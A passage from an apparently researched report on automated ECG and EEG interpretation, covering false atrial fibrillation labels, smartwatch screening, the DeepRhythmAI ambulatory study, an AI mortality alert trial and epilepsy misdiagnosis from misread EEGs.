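Its developers knew about this weakness and wrote that programs still had difficulty telling atrial fibrillation with a fast heart rate from a fast normal rhythm with frequent premature beats. For flutter, they had added a rule that detects regularly spaced peaks above a threshold. The rule raised sensitivity from 27% to 79%, but regular leg movement can also produce regularly spaced peaks.

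The Glasgow program offered a long report, which printed reasons with each diagnosis, and a brief one, which left them out. Mortara Instrument's guide to its own ECG program also describes an "optional reason statement." Lindow and colleagues do not report which style the Swedish clinics used, so the physicians may have seen only the diagnosis, or they may have seen the reasons and accepted the wrong diagnosis anyway.

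A printed reason such as "no P waves found" might have led a physician to check for P waves, see them in V1 and catch the error. In the case of the moving leg, a printed reason might have done harm. If it had read "regular atrial waves, 300 a minute", the physician would have found waves at that rate on the tracing, and could have identified their source only by comparing the tracing with lead I.

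The study did not test whether showing physicians the reasons for the computer's readings would have helped, and the records do not show why the 36 wrong labels went uncorrected. A physician might have looked for P waves and missed them, skipped the tracing, or deferred to the computer out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer against one's own evidence. A printed reason could help in the first two cases, but a physician who trusts the machine may also trust its reasons.

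Lindow and colleagues propose a different remedy, which needs no explanation from the program. Every patient in Sweden who starts an anticoagulant goes through an anticoagulation service, which could have skilled readers check the ECG first. The workload looks manageable, since the program labelled 988 patients in six months, about 38 a week for the whole region, and only those about to start treatment would need the check.

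### Errors in hospitals and at health checks

An older hospital study found more wrong labels, but physicians corrected them more often. Bogun, Anh and colleagues reassessed 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004). The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), from 382 of the 1,085 patients. The ordering physicians did not correct the error for 92 of those 382 patients (24%), about half the Swedish rate. Even so, 39 patients (10%) received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. In Kronoberg, 12 of 89 patients (13%) received anticoagulants.

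Forty-three of the hospital patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes. That diagnosis is hard to remove from a patient's record because a later ECG with a normal rhythm does not rule it out.

In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs from a Korean hospital, including those without an atrial fibrillation label. The computer program had wrongly labelled 98 of 938 ECGs (10%) as atrial fibrillation and missed the arrhythmia on another 119. Physicians left only 17 of these 217 errors uncorrected, and none had serious consequences. Wrong labels therefore seem to do less harm where physicians read many ECGs or have a cardiologist nearby, although the three studies also differ in software, patients and decade.

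False labels were much rarer at Japanese health checks. Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, reviewed 50,000 consecutive check-up ECGs and judged the automatic diagnosis inappropriate in 1,108 (2.2%). Of these errors, 54 concerned atrial fibrillation, and most of those 54 were false labels on ECGs with sinus arrhythmia or frequent premature beats, much like the errors in Sweden.

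Katoh and colleagues say that recognizing P waves is a primary factor in the accuracy of automatic diagnosis, and that even experts sometimes struggle to see these waves. They also complain that manufacturers do not disclose the details of their programs, which makes it hard to find out why a measurement went wrong.

### When the arrhythmia is rare

In Kronoberg, 91% of the labels were correct, but that share depends on how common the arrhythmia is among the people tested.

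Of the 988 patients the program labelled, 899 had one of the two arrhythmias and 89 had neither. If the program missed no true cases, 12,112 patients in total had neither arrhythmia. Its false-positive rate, the share of people without the condition who get the label, was then 89 / 12,112, or 0.73%. If the program had found only 90% of the true cases, the rate would be 0.74%.

Suppose the program reads the ECGs of 100,000 people, of whom 0.5% have atrial fibrillation. According to PhysioNet, a public collection of medical recordings, the frequency is below 0.5% at ages 40 to 50 and 5–15% at age 80. If the program's sensitivity is 95%, it finds 475 of the 500 true cases. It also wrongly labels 731 of the other 99,500 people (0.73%) as having atrial fibrillation, so only 39% of its 1,206 labels are correct. If physicians accepted 47% of the wrong labels, as they did in Kronoberg, they would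 diagnose about 340 people with an arrhythmia they do not have.

The flutter labels in Kronoberg show the same effect. The program wrongly reported flutter in about 0.2% of patients without flutter, and atrial fibrillation in about 0.5% of patients without atrial fibrillation. Yet a third of the flutter labels were wrong, compared with 7% of the atrial fibrillation labels, because there were only 53 correct flutter labels and 846 correct atrial fibrillation labels.

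The result for the 100,000 people depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which differs in the other studies. The results from Bae and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 1.05%, with a sensitivity of 88%. In the Japanese check-ups, the rate was at most 0.11%, a figure that counts all 54 errors about atrial fibrillation as false positives.

| Source of the error rates | Share with the arrhythmia | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True labels per 100,000 | False labels per 100,000 | Labels that are correct |
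|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindow and colleagues, as observed | 6.9% | 100% (assumed) | 0.73% | 6,910 | 684 | 91% |
| Lindow and colleagues | 0.5% | 95% (assumed) | 0.73% | 475 | 731 | 39% |
| Bae and colleagues | 0.5% | 88% | 1.05% | 438 | 1,046 | 30% |
| Katoh and colleagues | 0.5% | 95% (assumed) | 0.11% | 475 | 107 | 82% |

The Japanese rate probably fits healthy people best because it comes from health checks, while the Swedish and Korean rates come from people who were seeing a physician. The 39% may therefore be too pessimistic for a screening programme. But even at the Japanese rate, almost one label in five would be wrong, compared with one in eleven in Kronoberg. It is also unclear whether such screening does more good than harm. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend it for adults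 without symptoms.

### Newer software and smartwatches

ECG software has improved since 2016, but physicians still change many of its reports. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the first and final reports of 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, which uses GE's rule-based 12SL program. Physicians changed 42.2% of the reports in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023. Over the whole period, they deleted terms for abnormal rhythms from 28.3% of the reports that contained them. That figure covers twelve terms, so the rate for atrial fibrillation alone could be higher or lower. Nobody checked the deletions against an independent reading, so some may have removed a correct diagnosis.

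The individual mistakes are also familiar. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) show the ECG of a 78-year-old man whose first-degree heart block was labelled atrial fibrillation by the machine. The machine also labelled an 85-year-old's ECG as atrial flutter when a pacemaker was driving both the atria and the ventricles.

Smartwatches are also used to detect atrial fibrillation, but in people who are less likely to have it. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 studies and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. About 11% of the participants had atrial fibrillation, and at that rate 80% of positive results would be correct. If only 0.5% of people had it, the same accuracy would give 475 true positives and 2,985 false positives per 100,000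 people, so only 14% of positive results would be correct.

Some watches avoid false atrial fibrillation readings but miss true cases. In *Evaluation of the performance and reliability of a smartwatch*, one watch had a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of 75.5%. The study's other figures imply that it had about six participants with atrial fibrillation for every one without, so the specificity was measured on a small part of the sample.

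Background notifications rely on repeated pulse samples rather than a single test, and they raise fewer false alarms than one would expect from the 14%. The watch follows the pulse with a light sensor. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm in the Apple Heart Study sampled one minute of pulse every two hours, sampled more often after an irregular result, and notified the wearer only when five of six samples were irregular. A few premature beats will rarely meet that condition. Only 0.5% of the 419,297 participants received any notification over a median of four months. Stump and colleagues put the positive predictive value at 84% in that study and 91.6% in a similar one by Huawei.

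These percentages are hard to verify because few wearers completed the follow-up. Only about a fifth of the people notified in the Apple study returned an ECG patch, and about a third of the returned patches had recorded atrial fibrillation. The notifications may still have been correct for the other two-thirds, since the arrhythmia may have stopped before they put the patch on.

A pulse notification also gives the physician less to check than any ECG printout, because a light sensor cannot record P waves. Stump and colleagues write that such a notification must not be the only reason for starting an anticoagulant. Many watches can also record the ECG that guidelines require for the diagnosis, though only from a single lead. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* found these recordings most accurate when medical professionals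 read them. In one case from Basel, a Samsung watch labelled a recording as atrial fibrillation without giving a reason. The wearer, who had no symptoms, sent the recording to an online clinic, where a specialist needed only the tracing to identify a normal rhythm with one premature beat from the ventricles.

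## An ambulatory ECG model that misses fewer arrhythmias than technicians

A ten-second ECG usually misses an arrhythmia that comes and goes, so physicians send many patients home with a small recorder to wear for days or weeks. A two-week recording contains more than a million heartbeats. Normally a technician goes through it with the help of software and selects episodes for a report, and the physician reads only the report. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak et al., 2025) tested whether a neural network called DeepRhythmAI could replace the technician. The network does not explain its output, but it missed far fewer arrhythmias than technicians did, so the study is a good test of London's view that accuracy protects patients better than understanding does.

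### Comparing the network with technicians

The recordings came from 14,606 patients in the United States, who wore a two-lead recorder for 14 days on average between 2016 and 2019. Most had palpitations, fainting, dizziness or suspected atrial fibrillation. In their ordinary clinical work, 167 certified technicians had already analysed the recordings. They used older software that detected events from measured features of the beats, and they checked each one and reviewed the whole recording. The researchers then ran the same signals through DeepRhythmAI, which had not been trained on any of them.

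DeepRhythmAI is a group of networks made by the Polish company Medicalgorithmics. One network locates the QRS complexes and marks stretches too noisy to read. Six others classify each beat, three using a long stretch of signal and the trend in heart rate, and three using the fine detail. The program averages their results. If the gap between two beats exceeds two seconds, another network, trained to tell real pauses from loose electrodes, can override this average. The program then converts the sequence of beat types into a rhythm. The code is proprietary.

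Cardiologists could not review all 211,010 days of recordings, so the researchers sampled them. For each type of arrhythmia, a script searched the recordings in random order and cut out a 34-second strip where the network, the technician or both had reported that type. It took at most one strip per method and type from each patient. It stopped after 500 strips for each critical arrhythmia and 250 for each less serious one, or when it ran out of recordings. The final sample had 5,235 strips, of which 2,236 were labelled as critical arrhythmias.

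Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, labelled every beat on these strips. The experts first worked separately, then resolved their disagreements, without knowing what the network or the technicians had reported. The sample also included strips of normal rhythm and noise, so the panels could not assume that every strip showed an arrhythmia. Because the script counted the recordings it searched, the researchers could convert the results into rates per 1,000 patients.

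A finding counted as missed if one method never reported that type of arrhythmia in the patient's recording but the other method correctly found it. For example, if a patient had atrial fibrillation on days 3, 5 and 9 and the technician reported only the episode on day 5, this did not count as a miss, because the patient would still have been diagnosed.

### Fewer misses and more false alarms

The network's sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. It missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. But it raised 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording, while the technicians raised 5. For two-week recordings, that is about one false alarm for every six recordings with the network and one for every 14 with the technicians.

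The false-alarm rates come from a secondary analysis that did not count confusing one critical arrhythmia with another as an error, since the physician would have been alerted anyway. Counted the same way, misses per 1,000 patients were 2.3 for the network and 39.4 for the technicians. For 1,000 patients with two-week recordings, replacing the technicians with the network would prevent about 37 missed diagnoses and add about 98 false alarms, or 2.6 false alarms for each miss prevented. This ratio is uncertain because the false-alarm rates had wide, overlapping ranges (6 to 74 for the network and 2 to 153 for the technicians).

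The results also differ greatly between arrhythmias. In this table, the last column is an approximate calculation from the published accuracy figures:

| Critical arrhythmia | Sensitivity, network | Sensitivity, technicians | Positive predictive value, network | Positive predictive value, technicians | Missed by technicians per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82% | 89% | 12 |
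| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 71% | 66% | 21 |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 66% | 91% | 6 |
| Third-degree heart block, any duration | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51% | 76% | 4 |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27% | 68% | 3 |

Almost half of the technicians' misses were supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles and is usually the least dangerous of the five arrhythmias. Pauses, third-degree block and ventricular tachycardia together accounted for about 13 of their misses per 1,000 patients. The network missed fewer than one of these three arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, but nearly three-quarters of its ventricular tachycardia labels were wrong.

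Johnson and colleagues call the network safe to use without technicians, partly because its negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was 99.9%. They compare this with the 99% that guidelines accept for a blood test used to rule out serious heart events. But the technicians also passed, with 99.1%. Negative results are nearly always correct when a condition is rare. The published figures imply about 0.7% of the patients had ventricular tachycardia, so a program that never reported it would be right 99.3% of the time. The number of missed patients is much better evidence for the network than this benchmark.

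The technicians did worse on longer recordings. They missed about eight times as many critical arrhythmias as the network on recordings of one or two days, and 18 times as many on those of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest that fatigue, time pressure, the limits of memory and the older software of 2016–2019 contributed. The study cannot separate these causes, so technicians with newer software might have missed fewer arrhythmias.

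### Limits of the study and who paid for it

The sample could not include arrhythmias that both methods missed, so the true sensitivity of both may be lower than reported, although this would not change which one missed more. The results also apply to only one network and one type of recorder. The study compared the network with technicians, so it does not show whether the network performs better than a cardiologist would.

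During the study, no physician received a DeepRhythmAI report, and nobody tracked patients' outcomes. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) write that false positives are generally not dangerous because the cardiologist who receives the report can correct them, but the study did not test this. In Kronoberg, primary care physicians accepted almost half of the wrong labels, and some patients took anticoagulants as a result.

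Public and charitable funders in Sweden supported the research. Medicalgorithmics supplied the technology, data curation and statistical analyses, and paid consulting fees to Linda Johnson, who led the study. Its employees wrote the script that selected the strips, and one of them ran analyses with Johnson. No company employees sat on the steering committee, and the panels did not know which method had flagged a strip, which limits how much these interests could have affected the labels. Other researchers can apply for the data, but they cannot rerun the network without the company's code.

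### What a missed arrhythmia can cost

The heart pumps no blood during a pause, so a pause of several seconds can make a person faint, which can cause serious injury on the stairs or at the wheel. In third-degree heart block, no impulses from the atria reach the ventricles, which then depend on a slow and sometimes unreliable backup rhythm. A pacemaker can treat both. If the report omits a recorded pause, the physician may conclude that the heart did not cause the fainting.

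In ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles produce a fast rhythm of their own. This rhythm can deteriorate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient dies within minutes unless someone restores the rhythm. The danger depends on how long the episode lasts and whether the heart is already diseased. A ten-second run may need little treatment in a healthy heart but can be a reason to implant a defibrillator if the ventricle is scarred.

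A missed case of atrial fibrillation can lead to a stroke. Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, put the risk of stroke at five times that of people without the arrhythmia. A quarter of patients with a stroke related to atrial fibrillation had not been diagnosed with the arrhythmia before they reached hospital. Anticoagulants reduce the risk of stroke by about two-thirds, but that figure comes from patients whose atrial fibrillation was found in ordinary care and who had other risk factors. Episodes that only continuous monitoring finds are often brief and unnoticed by the patient, and the benefit of treating them is less clear.

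### Finding silent atrial fibrillation does not always prevent strokes

Two drug trials cited by Wijesurendra and colleagues enrolled patients whose pacemakers or defibrillators had recorded short episodes that looked like atrial fibrillation. In NOAH-AFNET, an anticoagulant doubled major bleeding compared with a placebo, and any reduction in strokes, other clots and cardiovascular deaths was too small to distinguish from chance. In ARTESIA, another anticoagulant reduced strokes and other clots by 37% compared with aspirin but increased major bleeding by 36%. Strokes were uncommon in both trials, at about 1% of patients a year, so the drugs had few to prevent.

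The Danish LOOP trial, published in 2021, tested whether screening for atrial fibrillation prevents strokes. Physicians implanted a continuous heart monitor under the skin of about 1,500 people aged 70 to 90 who had risk factors for stroke, while about 4,500 similar people received usual care. Over more than five years, 32% of the monitored group were diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, compared with 12% of the others, and the monitored group were more than twice as likely to start anticoagulants. Strokes and other arterial clots affected 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the others, a difference that could have arisen by chance. The trial did not clearly show that monitoring prevents strokes, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

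The difference in diagnoses between screening and usual care can also shrink over time. In REHEARSE-AF, a British trial of 1,001 people, those who recorded a short ECG twice a week had almost four times as many diagnoses of atrial fibrillation after one year as those who received usual care (3.8% against 1.0%). After about four years, the totals were 43 with screening and 31 with usual care, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

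AMALFI tested a cheaper form of screening on 5,040 people in England with an average age of 77. Half of them received a patch by post, wore it for 14 days and sent it back to the manufacturer, iRhythm. A neural network analysed the recording and technicians reviewed its findings. The patient's general practitioner then received a letter stating whether the patient had been in atrial fibrillation for at least 30 seconds, and for what share of the recording. After two and a half years, 6.8% of the patch group and 5.4% of the control group had been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, and the patch group had spent only about two weeks longer on anticoagulants on average. Stroke is an exploratory outcome, so the trial may not settle whether the patch prevents strokes.

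Most of the patients in the DeepRhythmAI study had symptoms or a suspected arrhythmia, so the screening trials do not apply to them directly. But the trials are a reason not to count each additional case of atrial fibrillation as a stroke prevented. The network would find about 11 more cases than the technicians per 1,000 patients, and nobody has measured how many of those patients would benefit. The value of its higher sensitivity is clearer when a patient who faints has a long pause.

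### Checking the label against the strip

Johnson and colleagues intend physicians to confirm the episodes that the network selects. Physicians can do this only if the report includes the ECG strips as well as the labels, though the paper does not reproduce a report. With the strip, a physician can check a label without being given reasons for it, as with an ordinary ECG. The study's panels worked in much the same way, labelling strips from the tracing alone, with the QRS complexes marked but no diagnosis or reasons given.

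But the panels are a poor guide to ECG reading in an ordinary clinic. Each had three specialists, who spent more than 30 hours on the task and had to agree on every beat. In a study cited in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), general practitioners and less experienced physicians diagnosed atrial fibrillation from ECGs with 80% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

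Suppose such a physician checks 100 of the network's atrial fibrillation labels, 82 correct and 18 wrong. At those rates, the physician would reject about 17 of the wrong labels but also about 16 of the correct ones. The number of errors would stay at about 18, though most would now be missed arrhythmias instead of false alarms. In practice, the label would influence the reading, and the strips might be easier or harder to read than the ECGs in that study. The example still shows that a strip protects patients only if the person reading it can interpret it accurately.

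A reason could help such a reader by pointing to the decisive part of the strip. For example, a fast rhythm with wide QRS complexes may be ventricular tachycardia, or it may start above the ventricles and reach them through a delayed pathway. Johnson and colleagues note that a single capture beat, in which an impulse from the atria gets through and briefly activates the ventricles normally, proves that the rest of the rhythm is ventricular. A busy physician could overlook one such beat among 80. If the report listed "capture beat at 14 seconds", the physician could find it quickly and judge whether it was real. The study did not test giving reasons like this, but they might be most useful for ventricular tachycardia, where most of the network's labels were wrong.

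Strips and explanations don't help much when the network reports no critical arrhythmia in 14 days. If it missed an episode, the report can't include a strip of it or explain which features indicated it. A graph of the heart rate over the two weeks might reveal a long pause or a sudden fast rhythm, but few physicians have time to search a million beats. For these reports, the physician has to rely on how often the program misses arrhythmias in tests. The blog post likewise argues that a physician deciding whether to trust a model mainly needs to know how likely the report is to be wrong.

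A strip also doesn't help with findings that no person can see on an ECG, such as a weakly pumping ventricle. One large trial tested an output reporting this kind of finding and measured how many patients died.

### An alert that gave no reason

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a network that estimates a patient's risk of dying from a 12-lead ECG. The trial included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. According to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), the physicians worked in emergency or internal medicine, and their patients needed an ECG for many reasons, including surgery, symptoms and known heart disease. The researchers randomly assigned patients to two groups. For one group, physicians received the network's report, with a warning message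 if the risk was high. For the other, they read the ECG as usual.

The network sent a warning when the patient's score was higher than that of 95% of a broader population used in earlier research. About 10% of emergency patients and inpatients exceeded this threshold, because they were sicker than that population. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Applying an artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiographic system for reducing mortality*, the message stated that the ECG indicated a high risk of mortality and added, "Please intensively attend to patient's conditions." It linked to the ECG and the network's prediction but did not name a diagnosis or any feature of the signal.

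Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The upper end is so close to 1 that the overall benefit could be very small. Nearly all of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol puts the difference at seven fewer deaths per 100 of these patients. They made up about a tenth of all patients, so this matches the overall difference of 0.7 percentage points.

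Nobody knows exactly how the alerts prevented deaths. Patients with high-risk ECGs received more intensive care when their physicians were alerted, and 0.2% of them died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% in the control group. That difference accounts for only about two of the seven deaths prevented per 100 patients, so most of the prevented deaths must have been from other causes. Perhaps the alerts prompted physicians to re-examine these patients sooner, and the examination showed what was wrong.

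This trial is good evidence that an unexplained output can help patients. But the alert only flagged patients for attention, and physicians still decided on the diagnosis and treatment. A false alert might waste an hour or an intensive care bed, whereas a false label of atrial fibrillation can put a patient on an anticoagulant for years. No group in the trial received alerts with reasons, so the trial cannot show whether reasons would have saved more or fewer patients. Thirteen of the researchers may profit from the algorithm's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals, because their institution has licensed it to the manufacturer Quanta Computer.

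Later research has not yet confirmed the effect on mortality. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an August 2026 review, included no other randomised trial whose main result was a reduction in deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial among hospital inpatients, tested a network for detecting hearts that pump weakly. Mortality was 4.3% with the network and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00). Similar shares of patients in the two groups had a heart ultrasound (17.1% and 17.3%), so the network's results do not seem to have changed how often physicians checked for the condition.

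The EAGLE trial, which did increase diagnoses of weak pumping in primary care, gave physicians more to act on. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive result prompted an email suggesting an ultrasound scan, and the report included a short description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Physicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for not ordering it received further emails. The two trials also differed in their patients and settings, so the emails may not explain why only EAGLE found more cases.

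The Taipei hospital behind the mortality alert is now running a trial related to pacemakers and other implanted heart devices. The hospital plans to enrol 11,492 patients and finish on 31 October 2026, according to DecenTrialz's copy of the registry entry, *Proactive risk evaluation for cardiac implantable electronic device strategy using AI ECG*. The trial excludes people already diagnosed with third-degree heart block or ventricular tachycardia.

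## Epilepsy diagnosed from misread EEGs

An ECG recorded during an arrhythmia can settle the diagnosis because it shows the arrhythmia itself. But most patients have a routine EEG some time after an attack, and it rarely captures a seizure. The reader instead looks for epileptiform discharges, which appear between seizures and make epilepsy more likely without proving it. If the reader mistakes a harmless waveform for a discharge, the physician may diagnose epilepsy in someone who has never had a seizure.

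### A diagnosis based on the patient's history

Physicians diagnose epilepsy after two unprovoked seizures more than 24 hours apart, or after one if the risk of another is high enough. The International League Against Epilepsy sets that threshold at 60% over ten years, as Lemoine and colleagues report. Either way, the physician must establish that the patient had a seizure, usually from what the patient and any witnesses remember. The EEG matters most after a single seizure, when a discharge can raise the estimated risk enough for a diagnosis.

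An EEG cannot replace this history. A routine EEG after a first seizure misses most cases of epilepsy, so a normal recording does not rule it out, and an abnormal one does not prove it. *Electroencephalography in the Diagnosis of Genetic Generalized Epilepsy Syndromes* (Seneviratne, Cook and D’Souza, 2017) puts the share of healthy adults with epileptiform findings at 0.5%. Technicians also flash lights during the test to provoke discharges, which then appear in 0.3–4% of adults with no history of epilepsy and in 14.2% of children without symptoms.

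*Overcoming traps and pitfalls leading to misinterpretation of normal EEG variants* (Gélisse, Benbadis and colleagues, 2024) advises physicians never to diagnose epilepsy from epileptiform waveforms alone. An epileptologist interviewed for MDedge's *AI-Assisted EEG Interpretation Is Here to Stay* describes the EEG as one piece of evidence and says that AI cannot yet replace the patient's history and a good eyewitness account.

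In practice, the account of the episode is often poor. Lemoine and colleagues note that witnesses can be unreliable and that fainting can look like a seizure. Suppose a woman faints on a hot train and her arms jerk a few times. Her EEG contains a harmless sharp wave over the left temporal lobe, but the report calls it epileptiform. Her neurologist takes the faint for a seizure and prescribes a drug. If she doesn't faint again, the drug seems to work, and if she does, the neurologist may raise the dose.

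A second EEG may not correct the error. If it shows no sharp waves, the neurologist can reasonably reply that routine EEGs miss most discharges. Gélisse and colleagues point out that harmless variants tend to recur in the same form in later recordings, so seeing the same wave again should make the reader more likely to suspect a normal variant, even though it appears to confirm the diagnosis.

### How often the diagnosis is wrong

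Lemoine and colleagues put the misdiagnosis rate for epilepsy at about 20%, and Seneviratne and colleagues give 20–30% for general practice and outpatient clinics. But Mcloughlin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Iatrogenic harm in functional neurological disorder*, report that between 2% and 71% of epilepsy diagnoses were false positives, depending on the study. A centre that sees patients referred because their drugs have failed will find more false diagnoses than one that sees everybody, so neither extreme is a good estimate for an ordinary clinic.

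These rates also include errors unrelated to EEGs, such as a misunderstood description of an attack, so they don't show how many false diagnoses a perfect EEG reader would prevent.

General neurologists without further training in EEG or epilepsy read a large portion of EEGs in the United States, according to *On-demand EEG education through competition* (Barfuss, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran a contest on a phone app in which participants judged whether a marked waveform in a ten-second stretch of EEG was epileptiform. At first, participants misclassified as epileptiform 34% of the waveforms that all eight reference experts had rejected. After 1,000 questions with immediate feedback, they still misclassified 18%.

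Only 15% of these participants were health professionals, so the error rates do not describe neurologists. But the 32 epileptologists who took part were only 78% accurate, compared with 90% for nine experts in a similar test. The app showed a fixed image, whereas the nine experts could rearrange and rescale the traces, which may explain part of the gap. This difference suggests that a neurologist needs the recording itself to check a program's label, not just a picture of the suspicious wave.

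### The harm from a false diagnosis and from a missed one

Antiseizure drugs can cause clumsiness and confusion, and some can harm a fetus. People can also lose their driving licence or job because of the diagnosis, which carries a stigma. Mcloughlin and colleagues quote a patient who had chosen a career and decided against having children partly because of an epilepsy diagnosis that later proved wrong. Other patients felt shame or anger when physicians withdrew the diagnosis.

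Many patients wrongly diagnosed with epilepsy have functional seizures, which resemble epileptic seizures but occur without epileptic activity in the brain. These attacks are involuntary and need a different treatment. In the studies that Mcloughlin and colleagues reviewed, the average wait for a diagnosis of functional seizures ranged from three to nearly nine years. In one group of 288 patients with functional seizures, 154 were taking antiseizure drugs but only 32 also had epilepsy, so at least 122 were taking the drugs without having epilepsy. A few of them may have been taking the drugs for pain or mood. In another study, surgeons had implanted nerve stimulators in 13 patients to control seizures that were later found to be functional.

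The most immediate danger is that physicians mistake a long functional seizure for status epilepticus, an epileptic seizure that does not stop by itself. The treatment is repeated doses of sedatives, which can suppress breathing. Of 980 inpatients whom physicians first thought had status epilepticus, 79 (8.1%) had functional seizures. In a study of 80 people admitted through an emergency department with functional seizures and no epilepsy, physicians put 15% on a ventilator. Some patients then developed low blood pressure or caught infections in hospital.

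Misread EEGs probably caused few of these emergencies, because physicians usually have to start treatment before anyone can record an EEG. An EEG during the attack could have prevented some of the harm by showing no seizure activity.

A misread EEG can also harm someone who has epilepsy. Gélisse and colleagues cite a report on patients with generalised epilepsy, which involves both sides of the brain from the start. EEG readers mistook harmless waves over the temporal lobe for signs of focal epilepsy, which begins in one area. The patients received carbamazepine, a drug for focal seizures, and their epilepsy got worse.

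When physicians miss epilepsy, patients go without treatment and may not know that they should stop driving. Lemoine and colleagues list injuries, road accidents and death among the risks of a delayed diagnosis. Some of these deaths are sudden unexpected deaths in epilepsy, which often happen at night and for which an autopsy finds no other cause. Frequent convulsive seizures are the main known risk factor, so controlling them is the best available protection.

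Gélisse and colleagues recommend that EEG readers not call a waveform abnormal when in doubt. They suggest a longer recording that includes sleep, a video-EEG (which films the patient during the recording), or a relative's phone video of an attack. This advice makes sense because failing to detect a discharge doesn't rule out epilepsy, and a convincing history can still lead to a diagnosis. Mcloughlin and colleagues add that in some uncertain cases, the danger of untreated seizures may justify trying a drug while tests continue.

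### Six criteria for an epileptiform discharge

The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN) has broken the judgement down into six features. Nascimento and Beniczky (2023), in *Teaching the 6 Criteria of the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology*, use them to train new readers, who call a waveform epileptiform if it meets at least four:

1. It has a pointed peak and two or three phases, meaning that it swings to both sides of the baseline.
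2. It is shorter or longer than the waves around it.
3. It is asymmetrical, with one side of the peak steeper than the other.
4. A slow wave follows it.
5. It disrupts the background activity.
6. The pattern of voltages across the scalp fits a source in the brain.

The sixth criterion excludes signals from loose electrodes, muscles and the eyes. Readers assess it on a voltage map, which shows where on the head the signal is positive or negative at its peak.

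Kural, Duez and colleagues (2020), in *Criteria for defining interictal epileptiform discharges in EEG*, tested the criteria on sharp waveforms from 100 patients with and without epilepsy. Video-EEGs of the patients' usual attacks had established who had epilepsy, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's opinion of the waveforms. In separate rounds, seven raters judged the waveforms by the criteria, by their own expertise, and with a method that calculates how the activity would look at its source in the brain.

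| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' own judgement | 92% | not given in the abstract | not above 95% |
| At least four criteria | 91% | not given in the abstract | not above 95% |
| At least five criteria | 88% | 81% | 96% |
| Activity calculated at its source | 90% | 85% | 96% |

The percentages are consistent with 54 patients with epilepsy and 46 without. The usual rule, which requires four criteria, produced nine errors. At least three were false positives, so it fell short of the 95% specificity that the researchers wanted. Requiring five criteria met that target, with two false positives, but resulted in ten missed cases of epilepsy, more than under the usual rule.

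The criteria did not make experts more accurate, but they may help less experienced readers. Kural (2023), in *The operational definition of epileptiform discharges significantly improves diagnostic accuracy*, asked seven trainees to judge 70 EEG samples, half from patients with epilepsy. The trainees were more accurate and agreed with each other more often when they used the six criteria. This is some evidence that naming features improves human readings, although the trainees identified the features without help from a program.

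Both experiments used preselected waveforms. In routine EEGs, readers first have to find such waveforms among thousands of others. Fewer of the patients have epilepsy than in the experiments, so a larger share of positive readings would be false, as with atrial fibrillation at health checks.

The six features are also not equally informative. *Optimized set of criteria for defining interictal epileptiform EEG discharges* (Kural, Tankisi and colleagues, 2020), a second study from the same group, kept only the spiky shape, the slow after-wave and the voltage map, and reached a specificity of 97% with a sensitivity of 89%. *A quantitative approach to evaluating interictal epileptiform discharges* (2023), from another team, describes a statistical model that measures all six features and combines them into a likelihood. Asymmetry, which the 2020 study dropped, received the largest weight (0.64),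 and duration received the smallest (0.09). The model shows that a program can base its answer on the same features that neurologists learn to check.

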